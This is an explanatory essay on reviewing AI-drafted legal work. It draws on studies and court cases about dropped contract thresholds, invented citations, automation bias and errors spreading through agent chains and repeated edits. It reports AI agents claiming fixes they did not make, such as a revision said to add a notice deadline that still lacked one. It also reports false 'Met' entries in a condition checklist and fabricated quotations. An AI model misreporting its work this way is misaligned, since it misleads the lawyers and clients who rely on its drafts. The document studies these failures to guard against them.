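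*RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied revision instead of first drafts. One agent finds a risk in a contract and passes on its category, its location, the words that cause it, an explanation and a suggested fix. A second agent revises the contract and a third checks the revision. The rate of failed fixes was 7.35% with all this information and 19.86% without the suggested fix. The revising agent rarely changed the wrong clause, but it tended to add a phrase like "to the extent reasonable" where the contract needed a firm limit, such as a cap.

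The agent did not always use the limit it was given. In one example, a clause made a service provider liable for all claims "regardless of cause", and the first agent suggested a cap equal to the previous 12 months' fees. The first revision narrowed the liability but left out the cap. The third agent compared the revision with the suggestion and reported the omission, and the final version included the cap. In another example, an ordinary model without this system identified that a clause had no deadline for giving notice and reported fixing it, but the revised clause still had no deadline.

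The rise to 19.86% probably overstates how much a suggestion improves legal judgment. GPT-5, which had also helped create the list of risks, graded a small model's revisions and was told to look for numbers, time limits and caps. The suggestions could supply these, so a model without a suggestion might have had to make up a figure to pass. In a real contract, an invented cap would be worse than a vague phrase because it would look like something the parties had agreed. It is safer to give the model the exact figure or, if nobody has chosen one, to tell it to leave a placeholder.

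### More instructions, more omissions

The threshold was one of several instructions to the Calder agent, and models drop more instructions as the number grows. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements for a short text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight in only 5.7% of texts. The chance of meeting every requirement fell below 50% at seven requirements for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

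Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every condition is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. A model that meets each of 12 conditions 95% of the time will meet all 12 in about 54% of drafts (0.95^12). Likewise, a model that meets each of eight requirements 41% of the time would meet all eight in fewer than one in a thousand texts. The observed rate of 5.7% is much higher, presumably because the average combines weak models with a few strong ones that account for most of the successes.

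Telling the models to plan first did not change the limit. Letting them correct their own text, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two requirements.

These were artificial writing exercises, and a threshold may be easier to keep than the requirements they tested. Models were much better at meeting requirements they could settle with one decision than those they had to track through the whole text. Putting "$250,000" in one clause seems closer to the first kind, while using the same measure of value in a warranty, a schedule, a memo and 40 summaries is more like the second.

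Models may also drop conditions when instructions conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three commercial models with up to 20 instructions at a time. With one instruction, each model followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some failures were unavoidable because the study combined instructions at random and a few pairs were impossible to satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Instructions from clients and partners can conflict too. A partner may ask for a one-sentence warranty that also defines how to measure payments. The model may then keep the sentence short and leave out the definition without saying so.

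Changing the format of a very long list of rules won't make a model follow all of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. At 80 rules, no response followed all of them, whether the prompt presented them as bullets, plain text, prose or a table. A firm that attaches its whole style guide to every request may be giving the model close to 80 rules without realising it.

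*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the wider research and reports that when a prompt contains a very large number of instructions, most errors are omissions. Results on more realistic tasks vary. In one test, the best model fully met fewer than 30% of the instruction sets from real agent applications. In another, which used expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, the best models passed about three quarters. The tests differ too much to give a general failure rate for legal work.

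The same review describes a simple remedy, which is to repeat all the requirements at the end of the conversation. In a study of conversations with up to 20 turns, this helped models meet a larger share of the requirements, with an average increase of 22.3 percentage points. A firm whose instructions are scattered across several emails could try collecting them in one place and repeating them just before it asks for the draft. It could also request the warranty separately from the 40 summaries, so that each request has fewer conditions.

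### Turn the instructions into numbered conditions

Before drafting starts, somebody should go through the instructions, including emails and comments on earlier drafts, and write each condition on its own numbered line. An agent can propose the list, but a person should compare it with the instructions, because if a threshold is missing from the list, a draft without it will pass a check against the list.

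A threshold usually needs several lines, one for each part, because a draft can keep the figure and lose the rest. The firm's instruction for Calder specifies an amount, a period, what to measure and that each contract is counted separately. The amount must be "more than" $250,000, so a contract worth exactly $250,000 stays off the schedule.

The agent should return the list with the draft. Against each condition it should quote the clause that meets it or give a reason for leaving it out. The drafter of the fizzy-drinks law did the latter when the clause omitted the number of drinks sold. For the model's version of the Calder warranty, the completed list might include these rows:

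| Condition | Agent's entry | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The warranty covers only contracts worth more than $250,000 a year | Met: "Schedule 4 lists every contract" | The quoted words contain no figure |
| 2. Value means payments in the last financial year | Left out to keep the warranty short | The partner has not agreed to this |
| 3. Schedule 4 uses the same test as the warranty | Met: "Contracts over $250,000" | The schedule has the figure, but the warranty does not |

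The agent's first entry is wrong, but a reader can spot the mistake in a few seconds from the quotation. The second entry is a proper disclosure, and the partner can accept or reject the reason. The third would reveal a mismatch that neither document shows alone.

Numbering the conditions may also help a weaker model follow them. Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite each set of instructions as a numbered checklist that grouped related items and noted which should take priority in a conflict. This raised the share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini followed by 3.3. It made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three. For a firm that uses a leading model, the list will probably be more useful for finding omissions than for preventing them.

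Letting another model check for the conditions unsupervised is risky. Kutomanov cites a study of answers to ten simultaneous instructions in which the success rate was 65.7% according to a model judge and 21.3% according to a program. A program can find every "250,000" in the documents almost instantly, but a person still has to check what each figure applies to.

The reviewer should go through the list again after the last edit, since a revision can lose a condition that an earlier version met.

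### Try the clause on the contracts

Mik points out that nobody can run a contract before signing it, as a programmer can run code, but a reviewer can test a threshold by applying the drafted words to contracts whose values are already known. For Calder, the right wording should pick out nine contracts. The model's warranty picks out 40, and the clause that counts only licence fees picks out eight. "Every material contract" doesn't give a definite number, which is reason enough to send it back. Comparing the names as well as the totals is useful, because one wrongly included contract could cancel out one wrongly excluded.

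A few awkward cases will test the wording further:

- a contract worth exactly $250,000;
- a contract that began in October and has cost $130,000 so far;
- two contracts with the same supplier, worth $150,000 each.

The partner should decide, without looking at the clause, whether each belongs on the schedule. If the clause leads to a different answer, either the draft has lost a condition or the instruction was unclear. The numbered list can't reveal an unclear instruction, because it copies the instruction.

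The list also can't include a condition that nobody thought of. The German distribution contract is worth only $60,000, so a warranty that meets every condition here will still leave it out. To get it onto the schedule, a lawyer has to add another numbered line for contracts that restrict Calder's business, whatever their value.

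## Why polished drafts are harder to review

A reviewer who applies the warranty to Calder's 40 contracts will find the missing threshold, however well the sentence reads. But many reviewers read the draft from beginning to end and stop to check whatever looks wrong, and a language model's mistakes often look like the rest of the page.

### The cue that goes missing

People leave traces in a draft when they are unsure. The junior lawyer put the unknown governing law in brackets. Another might paste a clause from an old deal in the wrong font, or write a clumsy sentence about a point they don't understand. A partner with an hour to review can check those places first.

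Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they use rough writing to decide where to look first. A language model writes a guess as smoothly as a fact it found in a file, so a smooth sentence no longer suggests that somebody understood the point. Reviewers also have more text to check, because a model writes much faster than a person.

Suppose 12 of the 240 facts in the contract summaries are unsupported, and the partner has time to check 24 of them, at two minutes each. In a rough draft, 24 facts might look doubtful, including 10 of the 12 unsupported ones, so the partner would find 10. In a polished draft, no fact looks more doubtful than the others, so the partner would check 24 at random and find only 1.2 unsupported ones on average. Finding 10 would mean checking about 200 facts, which would take nearly seven hours. If the agent summarised 400 contracts and made mistakes at the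 same rate, 120 facts would be unsupported, and the partner would still find an average of 1.2 in 24 checks. These figures are made up, and the roughness of a real draft is probably a less reliable guide to its errors.

Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer, calls the usual way of proofreading "recognition-based." Skilled readers predict what comes next, so they overlook missing words in their own work. Reading a brief aloud or backwards disrupts this prediction and helps them catch typos, but not invented quotations, which have no missing words and sound like the court. Ehrlich thinks expertise can make the problem worse, since experts accept plausible legal language more readily.

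He nearly filed such a quotation himself. His brief cited one case three times, and he had confirmed that the first two citations were accurate. The third included a short quotation that summed up the holding well but appeared nowhere in the opinion. He caught it just before handing the brief to his paralegal. By his own account, he had stopped paying attention to the case because he had already checked it. The two accurate citations may have contributed more to this lapse than the draft's style did.

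When reviewers can't judge a draft by its roughness, the number of citations is a poor substitute. Rao and colleagues put the same expert questions to several models. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 web addresses per answer, of which about 8.5% were dead. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% were dead. On average, a GPT-5.1 answer therefore had about four dead links, and a Gemini answer had fewer than one.

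*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests how well a reviewer can find errors by reading alone, although the reviewer was a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet reviewed drafts by another Claude model, each with a planted error, and could look up only a fixed number of lines. The paper tested different limits, with 25 drafts for each.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
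| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without any lookups, the reviewer caught nothing. With one lookup, it found the bad line about twice as often as a random choice would have (15%), so something must have guided its choice. It may have used cues in the wording, or general patterns in which kinds of line tend to go wrong. Human reviewers might do better or worse.

### Doctors reviewing drafts with errors

Most of the experiments with people come from medicine, where hospitals already use models to draft replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes one in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

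- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty reply unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

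These doctors were doing familiar work and knew they were supposed to review the drafts, so the experiment is good evidence that reviewing a draft by reading it lets serious errors through. It is weaker evidence about polish, because no group of doctors reviewed rough drafts or drafts by colleagues. At least 13 of the 20 also missed the misspelled drug name, a visible flaw of the kind reviewers supposedly look for. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

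Human review has worked better on dictated clinical notes. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may have worked better there because a clinician who dictated a note remembers what it should contain, or because speech software tends to produce odd words that stand out. A lawyer reading a model's summary of an unfamiliar contract has neither advantage.

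*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives a smaller example. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often doctors catch inventions, but this one was a specific claim they could check against the patient's treatment.

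### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

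| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A suggested rating contains no prose, so good writing can't be why the radiologists followed it. People will defer to a machine that gives only a category. The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate and didn't use a real product.

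Something similar happens with advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

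That average covers all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points in the cases with bad advice. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of them did. The course did not protect them, although nobody tested how untrained doctors would have done.

Wrong advice may be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. If that holds for lawyers, they will be more likely to notice a citation to a case that doesn't exist than a wrong account of a 40-page opinion.

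None of these experiments tests the effect of polish alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The nearest evidence is about the format of a model's explanation. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A familiar format may make readers less careful, but the two formats also gave the radiologists different information, so the study can't separate the effect of style from that of content.

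To test directly whether polish makes reviewers more trusting, researchers could plant the same errors in a rough draft and a polished one, then randomly assign reviewers to one or the other. Without such a test, the claim is a reasonable guess. The claim that polish removes a cue needs less proof, since a reviewer can't use brackets that aren't there, but how much such brackets help reviewers is also unknown.

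The models in these trials are no longer current. GPT-4o is several generations old, and the later trial described below used ChatGPT-5.1. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers could become less vigilant about the ones that remain as a result.

### What researchers say they check

Surveys suggest that people check less than they should, though one popular comparison doesn't prove it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, mostly in computing, and received 94 valid responses. They compare the 86.7% who said they always verify references from AI with the 41.5% who said they copy references without checking, and see this as a sign that people overstate how careful they are.

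The two figures come from different questions and different groups. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 65 said they would look up a reference from one if its title, author, year and venue all seemed right. Of all 94 respondents, 39 admitted that they had copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content, 26 of them rarely and 13 often. A BibTeX entry is a reference in a format that software can read, and people often copy one for a paper they have already found. The same person could truthfully give both answers, so although people probably do exaggerate their diligence in surveys, these figures are not evidence of it.

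Of 30 people surveyed who had reviewed papers for leading conferences, seven said they checked the reference list carefully, 18 skimmed it and five ignored it. Only two frequently clicked on a DOI link to see whether a paper existed. When reviewers did look at references, they were mostly looking for important work that was missing. Twenty-four had never suspected that a submission contained a fake reference. The group was small and partly recruited through social media, but its habits would explain how so many false references got through expert review.

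Reviewers also choose what to check for reasons unrelated to style. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) combined interviews with 12 peer reviewers and a survey of 203 researchers, and found that the effort they spent on a citation depended on its type. That is sensible if the types that reviewers skip are also the least important. Reviewers who work this way will probably miss a made-up citation for background information.

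### Too little time and nobody assigned

Many errors get through because nobody tried to find them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 86 of the 94 respondents said authors were mainly responsible for checking references, and only three said reviewers were. This arrangement fails when the author expects the reviewer to check, because then nobody does.

In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case that Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes, a law firm's post-trial brief cited a case that did not exist. The lawyer who drafted the passage, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT. She told the court that she knew other partners would review her work, and they did. Lead counsel said he did not consider checking cases part of his final review, and pointed out that the fake citation was one of 58. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases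 did not support the brief, including invented quotations and holdings.

In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000. It treated the lawyers' conduct after the errors were discovered, including their failure to disclose the full extent of the problem, as the most serious part. Several lawyers at the firm, including the drafter, had published articles warning about unverified AI output, so ignorance of the general danger is unlikely to explain the errors. The firm's policy made anyone using AI responsible for reviewing its output meticulously, but the drafter was relying on her colleagues to check it.

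*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) involved a similar gap between drafters and supervisors. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) recounts that unlicensed law graduates prepared arguments and collected authorities for two lawyers, who admitted that they did not ordinarily check the citations. The briefs cited nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and distorted real decisions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both for six months. It held that the lawyers committed the violation when they signed and filed the briefs, regardless of who had used AI for the research.

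Both cases can be explained without polish, because a lawyer who never looks up citations will miss a fake one in a rough brief too. At most, a tidy brief may have made it easier to assume that somebody else had checked the citations.

Checking references also takes a lot of time. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 doubtful references by hand. According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, chemistry students often spent more than an hour validating references from AI tools, and some lost interest in using the tools again. People who expect a model to save them time are unlikely to set aside those hours.

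A draft can also take longer to fix than it looks. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared replies drafted by six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with replies based on what health professionals had written. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports that the AI drafts often lacked clinical context and in some cases could add to the doctor's editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The equivalent for Calder would be a well-written contract summary that leaves out why the contract matters to the buyer.

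Poor division of work is only part of the problem. The primary care doctors were in charge of the check and still missed most of the errors, so whoever has that job also needs a better method than reading.

### Who will be able to catch the errors

Judge Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, has warned that relying too much on AI may stunt the development of young lawyers. The warning arose from a copyright case, *Hill v. Foundation Media LLC*. In September 2026, after the defendant had won, he ordered its lead counsel to explain some suspicious quotations and a citation in a brief. He imposed no sanction but called the episode a "wakeup call." Duane Morris reports that he told lead counsel who use AI to confirm that somebody has double-checked every citation, quotation and legal proposition, and suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft.

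His remarks on training are advisory. Duane Morris sees a circular risk in them, because firms rely on experienced reviewers to catch a model's errors while giving the model the work from which reviewers would gain that experience.

Some evidence suggests that experience helps. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, although they still got most of those mammograms wrong. In another small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, higher-level radiology trainees had less than a tenth of the junior trainees' odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but with only 20 trainees the true effect could be quite different. Neither study tested whether using AI during training prevents people from gaining that experience.

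This is compatible with Ehrlich's view that expertise is a liability, because the two concern different errors. An experienced lawyer is more likely to know that New Jersey law might treat Calder's merger as an assignment. But a lawyer can't tell from experience whether a court wrote the sentence attributed to *Halvorsen*, and an expert who agrees with the sentence has less reason to look it up.

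### Drafts that still give themselves away

Some AI drafts have obvious flaws. National Law Review describes decisions in *LiveVideo*, a New York case in which the plaintiff's papers had odd formatting, jumbled sentences and quotations from irrelevant cases. One brief still contained the chatbot's introduction, which began, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text." In June 2026 Judge Ho found that nearly all of a later batch of motions had signs of AI fabrication, including leftover pieces of prompts. He ordered payment of $85,056 in legal fees and costs. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions.

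Searching a draft for leftover chatbot lines takes a few seconds and is worth doing. Such a line is strong evidence that nobody read the draft before sending it on, so the reviewer should return the whole document instead of just deleting the line.

Finding none of the old cues is much weaker evidence about a draft than finding one. Someone can delete the chatbot's introduction and keep the invented case below it, or ask the model to tidy the formatting. Careless drafts are also the easiest for judges and opponents to notice, so they are probably overrepresented in published decisions. *LiveVideo* shows that some drafts still have the old cues, but not that the drafts with the most errors do.

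### Review methods that ignore appearance

The simplest method is to decide what to check before reading the draft. For Calder, the partner could list the governing law of each important contract, every sum of money and every authority that the advice depends on. The reviewer then checks each item against its source, using the citation-checking steps and the provenance table if the agent supplied one. *Counting the Bandages* supports this method, because its model reviewer caught no errors without lookups and caught more with every increase in lookups.

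The same experiment suggests a way to decide whether a full check is worth the time. The researchers told the reviewer to count three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error. Nine lookups therefore take 27 minutes, and they are worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. A Calder summary has six facts, which take 12 minutes to check. If a missed error would also waste ten hours, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error in the summary is above 2%. The calculation assumes that the check will catch any error. For the Orrin licence, where a mistake could do far more damage than the loss of ten hours, the partner should check every fact.

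Software can do some of the checking without being influenced by the prose. Ehrlich uses Westlaw's QuickCheck, which compares quotations in a brief with the cited opinions, but it checks only text inside quotation marks and so can't detect a wrong summary. The link-testing tool from Rao and colleagues helped models remove most of their dead links, but it couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of the addresses worked, often because a site blocked the tool or required payment. In a sample of 600 of these addresses, 89% were live or merely blocked. The evidence for this kind of tool is strong, but it covers only the errors the tool tests for.

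A rating from other models can also direct a reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, and a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be small, and the trial doesn't show which part helped. Still, the traffic light gives the doctor a reason to look harder at one case than another, much as the old cue did.

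Using several different models for this seems best. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when a firm combines tools. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A second or third model may therefore help little in finding a dropped threshold, and the reviewer still needs the list of conditions.

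Reviewers could also work out their own answer before reading the model's. A partner who spent five minutes noting whether the merger needs Orrin's consent would soon have to ask which law governs the licence. This applies Judge Subramanian's suggestion about first drafts on a smaller scale. It should help if reviewers miss errors because they look for confirmation of what they have just read, one explanation the researchers offered for the primary care doctors' mistakes. None of the trials here tested this approach, so a firm might reserve it for the few points that would change its advice.

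Finally, a sign-off sheet should name the person responsible for each check. "Reviewed by" is too vague, because four partners can each review a brief without opening a single case. The sheet should name who looked up the authorities, who compared the draft with the instructions, and who traced the figures to the contracts. The evidence for this comes from court cases, not experiments. But in *Jordan*, a space for the name of the person who had opened the 58 cases would have made lead counsel realize, before he filed the brief, that he didn't know who had.

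## How one error spreads across many documents, and how to contain it

A sign-off sheet shows who checked each document, but not whether the documents share a mistake. Suppose the firm divides Calder's 40 contract summaries among eight associates for review. If the agent put the same wrong sentence in every summary, each associate may take it for standard wording. This is a shared-source error, one mistake that appears in several documents because they came from the same template, summary or earlier draft. It is easy to overlook because the documents are consistent with one another. It can also take little work to fix, because correcting the source stops the firm from copying the mistake into more documents.

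### A shared template or prompt

Suppose the agent writes each summary by filling in a form from an earlier deal. The form already has the line "Governing law: Delaware", and the agent changes it only if a contract names another state. The Orrin licence stops before its general clauses, so the agent leaves the line in that summary. It does the same for any other contract whose governing-law clause is missing.

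A prompt can have the same effect. If the firm tells the agent to skip contracts worth less than $250,000 a year, the agent will leave out the $60,000 German distribution contract and miss every exclusivity clause in the other small contracts.

*The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 law journal article by Haber, describes an automated service that wrote sports reports with template errors and leftover placeholder text. Fifteen Gannett newspapers in several states ran the reports because they all took the same feed without checking it. Readers noticed the errors and mocked the stories. They might have taken longer to notice if the service had filled the blanks with invented scores.

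The model can be a shared source too. Haber argues that one prompt could give lawyers at different firms the same invented precedent, which would then seem to have independent support. The evidence for this is mixed. A study that Haber cites, of 576,000 samples of AI-written code, found that 43% of the invented software package names recurred consistently when the researchers repeated the query. But the models that Topaz and colleagues tested almost never reproduced a published fake reference. Package names are short and describe what the software does, so there may be fewer plausible ones for a model to generate. Either way, getting the same case twice from one model does not confirm that the case exists.

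### A summary that replaces its source

Nobody wants to reread 40 contracts to write a memo, so the memo's author works from the summaries. Any mistake in a summary then goes into the memo, and so does any fact that has changed since the agent wrote the summary. If the seller sends the missing pages of the Orrin licence on Wednesday, a memo based on Monday's summary will be out of date on Friday.

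Models are poor at detecting outdated notes by themselves. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested subagents that inherited notes from earlier work. When they received an outdated note without a current one, every model tested followed the outdated conclusion, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The strong models performed well when they had both notes, because they could compare them. Choosing a better model therefore won't help much if the folder contains only an outdated note.

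*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers damaged the stored memory of agents built on models from six providers. Outdated entries did the most harm, lowering scores by 32 to 58 points depending on the provider, and conflicting entries did the least. This may be because a conflict gives the model a reason to recheck, while an outdated entry looks like any other fact. The size of these drops is uncertain because the automatic scorer only approximates whether an answer is correct, but the order was the same for all six providers.

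A firm can reduce the risk by putting a date and a list of source files on each summary. When a new document arrives, somebody should replace the summary and remove the old one from the agent's folder. Anyone drafting advice on an important contract should read the contract itself.

### One agent's guess becomes another's premise

An agent system may divide a job into stages, with each agent working from the previous agent's text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that merely repeats a false claim and one that adopts it as a premise for its own reasoning. Adoption is harder to trace because the original words may disappear. In the Calder deal, the guess about Delaware law might pass through four documents:

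| Document | What its author used | How the error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of contract 17 | The first 11 pages of the licence | "Delaware law governs the licence." |
| List of required consents | The 40 summaries | "Orrin: not needed" |
| Memo to the buyer | The list of consents | "Three contracts require consent." |
| Closing checklist | The memo | No entry for Orrin |

A search for "Delaware" finds only the first document. The checklist is missing a task but contains no false sentence. An agent that compares the memo with the list of consents will find that they match and will approve both.

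*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how well a final check works in a chain of agents. A researcher agent passed its text to an analyst, then a writer, then a reviewer. Each agent after the researcher saw only the text passed to it, not the sources. In one example, the analyst calculated an 8.3% annual increase from a figure that the researcher had made up. With no checks, 60.7% of the false claims reached the final text. Checking only at the end reduced this to 58.4%. At the last handover, nearly 90% of the false claims had changed so much that no later check could have recovered the original.

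The poor result is partly due to the design, because a reviewer who could open the sources would do better. But some firms do ask a second model to "review the memo" and give it only the memo. Checking the summaries against the contracts before any other agent uses them would be more useful. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both tracking where each claim came from and having agents check each other. For the Calder documents, that would mean passing on the provenance table with the summary, including any row marked "not found".

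A longer chain of agents doesn't necessarily add errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a ratio that is above one if the chain adds errors and below one if it removes them. In that paper's design, each agent receives the original prompt as well as the previous agent's text, so it can compare the two.

### Edits that change text nobody asked to change

An agent can also damage a correct document while editing it. If a partner asks for a new party name in the master warranty and the agent also drops "more than $250,000", every document later made from the master will lack that threshold.

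The main evidence comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, an April 2026 Microsoft Research study by Laban, Schnabel and Neville. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code. Each of the 310 test environments had a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model didn't need.

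The researchers paired each instruction with its opposite so that they could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model was told to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and, in a new session, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers repeated this with ten pairs of instructions, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each pair.

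A separate program for each domain makes the comparison. It converts the document into structured data and gives a score from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not. The statement that the best models corrupted 25% of the content therefore means that their average score fell to about 75%, not that a quarter of the words were wrong.

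| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs that lost at least 10 points in one pair of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about 50%. A few large failures caused about 80% of the total loss, while many pairs of edits left the document almost untouched. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Checking a document's length may reveal deletions but won't reveal an altered figure.

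Even the first pair of edits caused a large loss in 6.5% of Gemini's runs and 13.9% of GPT-5.4's. At those rates, a firm that put 40 documents through one pair of edits each would damage about three to six of them.

Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens, the length of a contract of around 7,500 words. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points.

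These figures probably overstate the risk of changing a party's name, because the edits were deliberately demanding, and splitting or merging a whole document was harder for the models than a local change. Most of the models also did almost no damage to Python code, so the results depend heavily on the type of document. But the models completed only part of the instruction in about one step in six. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, which may have raised the scores.

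In May, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) called the evaluation a stress test and put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%. It also said that the score does not measure whether the model completed the task, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks and specialised tools. The claim about commercial systems is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of one. A firm choosing a drafting product should ask the supplier for such measurements.

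The study suggests starting each new document from a protected master copy instead of the last edited version, so that damage can't build up. After every edit, someone should also run an ordinary comparison program, which marks every change between two versions, and reject any change outside the clause they meant to alter. Asking a model whether anything else changed is less reliable. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well documents had kept their meaning, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from scoring programs on the harder cases. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked so much like the originals.

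### Errors that other people reuse

A firm can correct its own files, but it loses control of an error once somebody outside relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, as lawyers commonly do in American courts. The wife appealed, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and sent the case back.

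Before the appeal, readers who found those cases in the order had more reason to believe in them than readers of the lawyer's draft, because a judge had signed the order. Search tools can make this worse, since, as Haber points out, a tool that looks up legal authorities will repeat a false precedent if its database already contains one. This is another reason to read the opinion itself, not just an order that cites it. False references can also enter the permanent scientific record. Most of the false references that Zhao and colleagues followed from preprints were still there after journal publication.

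### Should regulators target the spread of errors?

Haber argues that they should. Existing rules mostly deal with separate harms, institutions that deploy AI and individual misconduct. In Haber's view, they miss errors that pass from one professional to another and gain authority on the way. The article proposes action at five stages:

1. Prevention: developers reduce the number of errors their models produce.
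2. Containment: software warns professionals and makes them confirm that they have checked an answer before using it.
3. Control: courts, regulators and other reviewers look for AI errors before they accept a document.
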